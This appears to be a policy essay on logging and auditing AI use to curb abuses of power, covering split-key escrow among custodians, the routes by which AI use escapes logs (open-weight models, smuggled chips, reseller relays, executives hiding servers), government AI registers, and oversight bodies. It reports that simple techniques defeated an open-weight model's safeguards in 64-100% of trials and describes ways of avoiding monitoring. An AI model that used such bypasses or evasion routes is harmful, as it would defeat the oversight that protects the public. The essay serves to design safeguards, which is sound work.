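Unlike holding the keys to people's conversations, holding a copy of an AI log doesn't require weakening encryption. Clipper weakened a private channel between two people. Modern messaging services delete each session key after use so that a later theft can't expose old messages, a practice called *forward secrecy*. Key escrow would undo that protection. An AI provider already receives prompts in readable form, so it can store a log separately without changing how messages are encrypted or sent.

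An auditor can also usually wait a few days for last month's log, whereas a wiretap may need to catch a call while it is happening. Several custodians could therefore each keep part of the key offline, which removes one of the main objections in *Keys under doormats*.

A central store of records would still be a dangerous target, and Abelson and colleagues apply their warning to stored readable data too. Someone who steals a log can read the conversation directly, while someone who stole a Clipper key would still have had to intercept the calls.

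Blaze's attack showed that Clipper couldn't bind a user who controlled the chip that was supposed to report on them. An AI company's log could have a similar weakness, because although customers can't normally alter it, the company's executives might be able to. Escrow is therefore most useful for internal records if the data goes to the custodians automatically, before an executive can edit it.

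### Splitting the key among several custodians

Clipper needed both halves of a key, so either agent could block a wiretap by losing or withholding its half. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this by splitting a key so that, for example, any three of five custodians can recover it.

The method makes the key the value of a curve at zero. If the key is 7, a computer picks a random curve with that value at zero, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each of the five custodians one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Any three points determine a curve of this type, so any three custodians can work out the key. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two points, each with a different value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two custodians together learn nothing about the key.

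Suppose each custodian independently has a 10% chance of colluding in an improper opening and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one.

| Custodians needed | Chance of an improper opening | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

With two of two, both must collude, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But either can block access, and the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With three of five, an improper opening needs at least three colluders:

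10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Blocking also takes three people, because if only two refuse, three willing custodians remain. The two risks are therefore equal, and each is less than a tenth of the risk with one custodian.

The choice of custodians matters as much as the number. *Secret Sharing With Trusted Third Parties Using Piggy Bank Protocol* (2016) proposes splitting access to a locked phone among the police, the judiciary and the phone's maker, with any two enough to open it. But the police are also the ones requesting access, so if they decide to abuse their power, they need only one of the other two to help. On the figures above, the chance of that is 19%. Neither an investigator nor a company under investigation should hold a share.

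A custodian can also divide its own share among its staff. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024) describes splitting a log's key among several groups and requiring a majority of each group's members to agree before the group can use its part. Nobody can then get a group's part by bribing or threatening one person, and one lost password doesn't block access.

### When one leader appoints the custodians

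All of these figures assume that the custodians act independently. If one leader instead appoints all five, and they always do what the leader wants, they will either all collude or all refuse. If there is a 10% chance that the leader is corrupt, the chance of each abuse is also 10%, the same as with one custodian, and it would still be 10% with 50 appointees.

If the leader appoints only two of the five and the others remain independent, each risk is about 2.8%. If the leader appoints three, each risk returns to 10%, because those three can open or block the records on their own.

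Even 10% is too low an estimate of the chance that a request is blocked if the records are about the leader. A leader who would never search an opponent's records might still refuse to release their own, so the chance could be close to 100%. Clipper had this weakness because the president appointed the heads of both departments that held the halves of each key.

No one person should therefore be able to appoint, dismiss or defund three of the five custodians. A court could choose one, the two largest parties in the legislature could choose one each, and an independent trust and a body representing the public could hold the other two shares. Neither party could open the records without the help of at least two custodians it had not chosen. The custodians should also use different software and security contractors, because otherwise one successful attack could give a hacker all five shares.

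Several custodians should each store a complete encrypted copy of the log, because splitting the key does not prevent someone from deleting it. Encrypted copies are much safer than readable ones, since a thief would still need three shares of the key to read them. Clipper's agents similarly kept four copies of each half of a key.

### Rules for opening a record

The custodians also need rules on how long to keep the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time, or if agents work where accidents would be more serious. For records of a frontier developer's internal use, a year or two seems reasonable, because a plot may take a long time to discover. Opening the records requires three custodians, but any one of them should be able to postpone deletion for a month or so, because a short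 delay does much less harm than losing the only evidence.

Before opening a record, the custodians should normally see the court order rather than a certificate from the agency that wants the record. The order should name the person, the system and the dates. If the company uses a separate key to encrypt each person's records for each week, the custodians can release only what the order covers.

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes making it deliberately inconvenient for the police to unlock a phone. They would need the custodians' help and would also have to find a selected group of other people's phones and get a signature from each. That would make mass searches very laborious. The same requirement would probably go too far for AI logs, because a small auditor investigating a powerful company already faces enough obstacles.

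When custodians open someone's records, that person should normally find out. In a method called *transparent decryption*, trustees each hold a share of the key, and using the key properly leaves an entry that the person concerned can see. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) sensibly adds that people who can't get access to the list of openings should assume that someone has read their data. But this protection works only if the trustees behave correctly, since enough of them could still combine their shares in secret.

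Immediate notice would give a plotter the chance to destroy other evidence, so a court should be able to delay it for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and extend the delay only if investigators give new reasons. People named in the records should also get notice if the search reveals that someone may have wronged them. If an auditor finds that a police officer used AI to profile protesters illegally, the protesters have at least as much reason to know as the officer does.

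The public should be able to see how often the custodians open records, even while the details are secret. A dated entry could appear on a tamper-evident public list as soon as a record is opened, and the legal basis and outcome could be added when secrecy ends. There is a precedent in the United States, where the federal government has published yearly figures on wiretaps since the Nixon administration. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. But in the report for 2010, police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Similar figures for AI logs, including how often opening them exposed wrongdoing and how often it turned up nothing, would help legislators decide whether to keep the scheme.

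## How AI use escapes reporting

The custodians of a log can open only what somebody recorded, however well they guard it. People can keep their AI use out of the records by running a downloadable model, using their own chips or foreign ones, or going through a reseller. Those who control the logs can also leave out their own use.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer then has no prompts to store, no classifier flags and no account to close. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss of oversight is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies.

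Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They published this through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar finding with the earlier GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

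A user who switches to an open-weight model gives up some capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

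The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the tests they can see.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable. But these prices are for models that a company hosts, and the company can log prompts as easily as OpenAI can.

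Someone who wants no log at all has to run the model on a machine they control. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 8 to 16 high-end chips, or $200,000 to $400,000 at $25,000 each. Smaller models run on a home computer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that such models match frontier performance within a year. Hidden use therefore puts someone with a large budget about three months behind the frontier, and someone without one up to a year behind.

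Users can delete the logging software from an open-weight model, so a law can't rely on the model to keep a log. It can instead require logs from companies that host open-weight models and from organisations that use AI for high-stakes work, whoever made the model. The EU's AI Act will require them from such organisations for some uses. Criminal gangs would ignore this duty, but a police department that profiled protesters with an open-weight model would break the law by keeping no log, even if nobody could prove what the officer had typed.

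### Privately owned and foreign chips

An organisation that owns its chips gets no bill from a compute provider, so outsiders have no billing record of how much computing it used. A rich American can buy chips legally, and the seller's invoice may be the only outside evidence that the buyer has them. Most of what we know about hidden chips comes from China, where US export controls give buyers a reason to hide them.

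Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade figures also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

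Some of the alleged smugglers worked in the supply chain. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers, and called a senior manager at Nvidia its "central figure" (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). An American indictment alleges that three other people used false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors (MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). An inspector who only counts machines could mistake dummies for real servers.

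Nvidia said its checks had worked in another case, because the would-be smugglers never got chips from the company (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That may be true there, but Epoch AI's central assumption is that only about a quarter of diverted computing is discovered.

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and the people who supply them risk prison. Using Chinese chips instead means having much less computing power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

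The United States is responding by requiring more licences and customer checks. The Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, with an exception for some organisations headquartered in the United States (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)). But an American address is weak evidence of where chips will end up. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)).

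### Resellers and other intermediaries

When someone uses a closed model through a reseller, the provider receives the text but not the user's name or location. More than 80,000 relay servers help people in China use American models this way (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Each relay pools several accounts and gives customers its own access keys. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

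Anthropic bars Chinese firms from using Claude, but Ant Financial and ByteDance reportedly used it through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*).

Resellers often charge less than the official price, but their customers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

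The customer also has to trust a stranger. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 resellers, 15 of them run by individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity. Markovic reports that the software most relays use now includes a way to audit prompts. If a plotter used a relay to avoid being logged by Anthropic, the reseller could still log the prompts and might sell them.

The security firm Team Cymru found the relays and gave their addresses to the AI companies. Blocking the relays will be slow because the first 10,867 the firm confirmed were spread over 457 networks. Closing accounts helps, and identity checks make new ones harder to open.

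Lawful intermediaries are easier to deal with. A software company could assign a random code to each of its customers' users and attach it to every request that user makes. The model's provider could then link a person's sessions without learning who they are, and an investigator with a court order could get the person's name from the software company. In the police example, this would link the officer's requests over several months.

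### People who control the logs

An executive at a frontier developer may be able to keep a server out of the logging system or have a private project recorded as routine research. Nobody outside the company then has a record of the order.

The executive gives up almost no capability, money or time by taking this route. The executive gets the company's strongest model, possibly months before the public does, and the company pays for the chips. The main difficulty is finding an accomplice to configure the server, and an accomplice will become less necessary as AI systems take over engineers' work.

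The countermeasures, described in earlier sections, are automatically sending log entries to outside custodians, metering the machines, requiring a second person's approval and protecting whistleblowers. All of them need to be in place before a chief executive wants to hide something. They are untested against a chief executive who is determined to do so, and nobody has published figures on how often insiders avoid their company's logs.

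### Do mandates catch only the law-abiding?

A sceptic could conclude that a reporting law would burden honest users and miss everyone else. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) makes the related argument that open-weight models have advanced too far for restrictions on the strongest closed models to keep hacking abilities from criminals.

Mandatory reporting would mostly miss crimes that need little computing. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. No compute threshold could catch a purchase that small. Delivering the fixes faster would do more good than logging everyone's prompts.

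But many people who could avoid the logs don't bother. The Russian operators OpenAI caught in 2026 used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, though they could have downloaded a model that left OpenAI no record. The opportunists Forethought describes won't have prepared a way to avoid the logs either.

A mandate also makes evasion an offence, which is often easier to prove than the purpose behind it. The Justice Department says that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Those charges depend on where the chips were going, not on what anyone computed with them. Similarly, a prosecutor could charge an executive with running an unlogged server without proving that the executive was planning a coup.

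### Does exclusive access matter more?

Supporters of a narrow mandate can accept that open-weight use will escape it. An open-weight model gives a plotter no exclusive advantage, because the army, the courts and rival companies can download it too. On this view, the greatest danger comes from the strongest systems, which only a few people can use and which run in a few large data centres that officials can find.

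Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that an open-weight model with similar abilities arrived about five months later. The organisations used those months to fix the flaws, but someone with the same lead and worse intentions could have used that time to attack.

The advantage a lead gives depends on its length and on how fast models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the doubling time halved, the same lead would let them handle tasks about three times as long.

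These figures compare released models, but insiders get a model earlier. Adding Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use to Raschka's 93 days gives insiders a lead of about four and a half months. If open-weight developers caught up completely, logging AI use at a few companies would protect against much less.

The argument also depends on how many agents a plot needs. The table uses the same assumptions about agents, chips and prices as the earlier estimates. The lower chip count assumes 40% utilisation and the higher one 10%, since running a model is often less efficient than training it.

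| Agents working all year | Chips needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50–200 | $0.9–3.5 million |
| 10,000 | 500–2,000 | $9–35 million |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000–200,000 | $0.9–3.5 billion |

A million agents would be hard to hide outside a major company, but 10,000 would not. The 130 servers in the Taiwanese case could probably run that many, assuming each held eight chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but the remaining 29% equaled about 6 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so small hidden operations will get easier to run.

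The bigger weakness is that officials can see a data centre without seeing what happens inside it. If an executive hid 1% of a developer's 660,000 chips, a share too small to notice, those 6,600 chips could run 33,000 to 132,000 agents, all using the company's best model. A mandate aimed at the strongest systems is therefore only as effective as its ability to constrain people inside the companies that build them.

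Frontier developers are easier to hold to reporting rules than anonymous resellers. They have known addresses, thousands of employees and a great deal to lose, and a court can order them to install meters. That makes exclusive access the better target for a law meant to prevent coups, as long as the law includes those controls. Targeting exclusive access would do less about everyday abuses of power. A police chief who wants profiles of protesters doesn't need more capable AI than other institutions have, and could use an open-weight model on the department's own server.

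### What closing the gaps would cost lawful users

Most people who use open-weight models have nothing to hide from the public, though they may have good reasons to keep their data private. AISI notes that users can run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants, even where there is no signal. A duty to send every prompt to a central log would stop the farmers' tool from working offline and defeat the purpose of the broadcaster's licence.

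A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would deny these users future improvements without removing any model that criminals already have. Mozilla says Washington debated and rejected a ban in the summer of 2026. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to publish. American companies already use their models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which was fast and cheap. A company that had to switch to the best American open-weight model would currently lose about three months of progress.

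Stricter rules on resellers would hurt people who cannot buy access officially. Zhang and colleagues found that the code behind 187 research papers used unofficial resellers. Most of these papers came from places such as China where American companies restrict sales. Some of the researchers would lose their only access to the models they study, although many may have been using different models than they thought.

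Rules based on chip counts can be much narrower. A duty to register clusters of more than 500 high-end chips would exempt the cassava farmers, the broadcaster and nearly every university laboratory, but it would also exempt someone running 1,000 agents. Lowering the limit to 50 chips would cover that person, along with many ordinary businesses and research groups.

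## Can governments be made to disclose their own use?

Disclosure rules are harder to enforce against a government than against an AI company. If a company hides its logs, a court can fine it and the police can seize its servers, but a government commands the police and can declare the evidence secret. It may also be the body that collects everyone else's records.

Governments use AI in activities closed to everyone else, such as waging war, tapping phones and imprisoning people. Forethought considers the existing checks on these powers weak and expects AI to weaken them further. It notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

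Officials and soldiers who refuse orders have been one check on the abuse of government power. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, several commanders disobeyed, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something much worse. Some commanders later testified about the orders they had received. If AI systems had carried out those orders, the best evidence might have been a log controlled by the government itself.

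### What public registers reveal

US federal agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI every year. President Trump first ordered this in 2020, and Congress later made it law. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the latest instructions from the White House's budget office, requires agencies to state what each use is for, who supplied the system, and whether the use is "high-impact". This roughly means that AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people. For high-impact uses, agencies must also report whether they tested the system first and whether people can appeal.

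US federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, though sources differ on the number of agencies and the rate of growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and growth of 105% in a year. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, gives 41 agencies and growth of 69%. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

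The lists do contain uses a government might prefer to keep quiet. One agency in the health department itself reported two AI tools that look for job descriptions and grants conflicting with President Trump's orders against diversity programs.

But agencies report poorly on the uses with the highest stakes. They classed 445 uses as high-impact, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about risks. Agencies also decide for themselves which uses count as high-impact. Between 2024 and 2025, they removed the higher-risk label from 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, they explained that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category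 too (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all. That seems a better test, because an official can nearly always claim to have also considered something else.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, told 15 agencies to correct or complete earlier inventories of their AI use. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for the agency to better classify its high-impact uses.

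Britain and the European Union have registers of their own, with similar gaps.

| Register | What public bodies must list | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Most uses of AI by civilian agencies | Defense Department and intelligence uses, and AI in national security systems |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Tools in central government that deal with the public or strongly influence decisions about them | National security uses, and most police tools, since local forces need not publish records |
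| EU database | High-risk systems that public authorities use | Military and national security uses, and police and border systems, which go in a closed section |

In 2024, Britain made algorithmic transparency records compulsory for central government departments, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 of them in January 2025. The EU database will probably have few entries until the AI Act's delayed duties begin in December 2027. Its non-public section is still better than a complete exemption, because regulators can read the entries.

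In the United States, federal inventories of AI use include policing. More than half of the Justice Department's listed uses support law enforcement, although agencies may withhold details that freedom-of-information law protects from disclosure. City police departments don't have to file these inventories.

All three registers list the tools governments use, not the instructions officials give them. A register that covered the police officer's case-management program might give its supplier and purpose, but it would not mention the request for profiles of protesters. The American rules also let agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents and summarising long reports. More than three-quarters of the major agencies have given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, and the public can't tell from the inventory what those employees asked it to do.

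### Are an official's prompts public records?

A log of what officials typed would fill that gap, but it may not count as a government record under current American guidance. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under it, using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. Even if an agency logs everything its employees do with AI, the log becomes a record only if the agency makes official use of it, for example to investigate someone. Text that stays on a supplier's platform does not necessarily count either.

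An agency can delete a non-record without the Archives' approval. It can also destroy some prompts that count as records, if they were only of short-term use and it no longer needs them.

Managers have an advantage over the public because they can turn an employee's chatbot log into a federal record by investigating suspected misuse, while citizens who suspect a manager of misuse have no such power.

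The Archives' concern is reasonable, since the law has never required officials to keep every rough note. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) replies that agencies which create no records of their exchanges with AI shield their decisions from oversight. This objection will become stronger as AI does more of the work. An official can usually explain a decision without the rough notes, but if an AI agent chooses whom to investigate, the prompt may be the only instruction anyone gave.

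A different law may require the White House to preserve the president's own AI chats. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of President Trump's AI use. Even if the White House preserves the chats, the public normally can't request a president's records until five years after that president leaves office.

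Britain has been more open in at least one case. In 2025, a journalist used the Freedom of Information Act to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the science and technology minister. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on, according to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*. The release did no obvious damage to the state, though questions about podcasts are not sensitive.

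### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier might object to misuse even if the government tells the public nothing. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in February Anthropic refused the change.

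In response, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the official record behind them "slim".

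The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could make a later version refuse a task that an earlier one performed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, calls this operational uncertainty and argues that judges should take it more seriously. That is a fair point about any supplier the military can't easily replace.

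Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", and that mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had to stay off-limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) explains why a promise to obey the law may not be enough. Agencies can legally buy data about Americans, and a capable model could combine many of these datasets to infer whom people know and what they intend.

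Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as unlawful punishment of a critic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic while calling it dangerous, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

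Part of the Pentagon's reasoning should worry anyone who hopes that suppliers will act as watchdogs, because it drew on an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court file that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Even if it was, other suppliers now know that asking how a customer used a model can count against them.

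Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A law could protect suppliers from that choice by requiring all of them to send certain records to a court or a congressional committee. The Pentagon would then gain nothing by switching to a company that asks fewer questions.

The public learned a lot from the lawsuits about contract terms and the government's reasons for its actions, but not what the Pentagon had asked Claude to do in Venezuela.

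### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military confirmed it used advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). One of the tools was Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

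AI's role in that strike is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported that month that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

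These accounts could all be true. Software can pass on an out-of-date label without malfunctioning, and a human can approve a target after a very brief look. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Sharing the work around the clock, 20 officers would each have had about 29 minutes per target, and two would each have had less than three. The military may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. The public doesn't know how many people reviewed them or for how long, so it can't judge how meaningful the human decisions were.

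A good log could settle much of this by recording the date of the imagery, whether a person or the software proposed the school as a target, what warnings appeared, and how long the reviewer took to approve the strike. Military investigators may already have all of this information.

Amodei's uncertainty is understandable. Forethought says that government contracts often require zero data retention, so a supplier could not look up the answer. Combined with the Archives' guidance, such a contract can leave no record of an exchange, because the supplier deletes its copy and the agency need not capture one if it doesn't consider the text a record. The agency must still document its important decisions, but investigators could not compare that official account with the AI system's original responses.

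The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would not help much either, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The death toll at Minab was more than twice the bill's threshold of 50. But a developer could leave such a danger out of its risk reports by assuming that the military would act lawfully, even though it often takes an investigation to determine whether a strike was lawful.

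### Forethought's proposals for government

Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to designate them as federal records. It also wants suspicious use to be flagged automatically to a surveillance court or congressional committees. It wants national security whistleblowers to gain the right to speak to Congress, and the GAO to get more capacity to audit AI used in national security.

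Designating the logs as federal records would override much of the Archives' guidance. An agency could then delete them only on an approved schedule, and journalists could request the parts that are not secret. Congress would also need to set a minimum storage period, because some approved schedules allow deletion very soon. The head of the Archives is poorly placed to protect the logs, since the president can dismiss whoever holds the job, as Trump did in February 2025. A custodian outside the executive branch should therefore receive a copy automatically.

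Automatic flags look better when compared with the current process at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012, the court approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected 11. Those figures understate the court's scrutiny, because judges also send applications back for changes. The presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications changed substantially over three months in 2013.

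The court's larger weakness is that it relies on applicants to be honest. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The judges had approved all four applications without knowing about these problems.

The same court got much better information from logs. An opinion the government released in 2023 describes more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database of intercepted communications. Some were searches for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, much like the police officer's request for profiles. Justice Department reviewers could find such searches because the FBI kept records of them. The court could then demand changes, but the public did not learn of the protest searches until almost three years after they happened.

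An automatic flag would give judges evidence that the agency had not selected. They would still need technical staff to understand it and the power to order an agency to stop. Ordinary courts may hesitate to intervene. Two of the three judges in the Anthropic case questioned whether they could second-guess the defence secretary at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

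### Inspectors, committees and whistleblowers

Inspectors general work inside agencies and can see most of their records, so they are well placed to audit classified AI. But the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, that government AI needs independent inspectors backed by law, and they cite those dismissals as a reason to distrust any executive's use of AI. The defence secretary can also stop an inspector's audit to protect national security, but must tell Congress.

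The GAO is safer because it belongs to the legislative branch and the president can't dismiss its head. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Besides adding auditors, Congress would have to narrow that exception before the GAO could insist on seeing the most sensitive logs.

Congressional committees have occasionally found out a great deal about what agencies did. Over several years, the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records about the agency's interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about the program. It could reach this conclusion because officers had described events in cables and emails at the time. However,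 the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations, and its officers improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using. A committee investigating AI use would need its own copy of the logs, on computers that the agency doesn't run.

Secrecy can also prevent legislators from disclosing what they know. In March 2013, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Senator Ron Wyden at a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew about the phone-records program but could not legally contradict the answer in public.

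The strongest evidence for whistleblower reform is a 2019 case in which an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. An inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Forethought's proposal would have let the officer take it to Congress directly.

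Whistleblowers may also need help making their case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes safety features for a scenario in which the US government takes over development of the most advanced AI. Staff would have a dissent channel that had to resolve their concerns rather than just file them, and a representative could speak for a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous. A board with legal authority from Congress could refuse permission to train a new model, which would make it much harder to ignore than a committee that can only ask questions.

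### What secrecy protects

A log of a military's AI use would be valuable to an enemy. It could reveal planned targets, informants' identities and what commanders don't know. Even a log that omitted the content of requests could warn an enemy, because a sudden rise in requests from analysts who cover one country might mean an attack is near.

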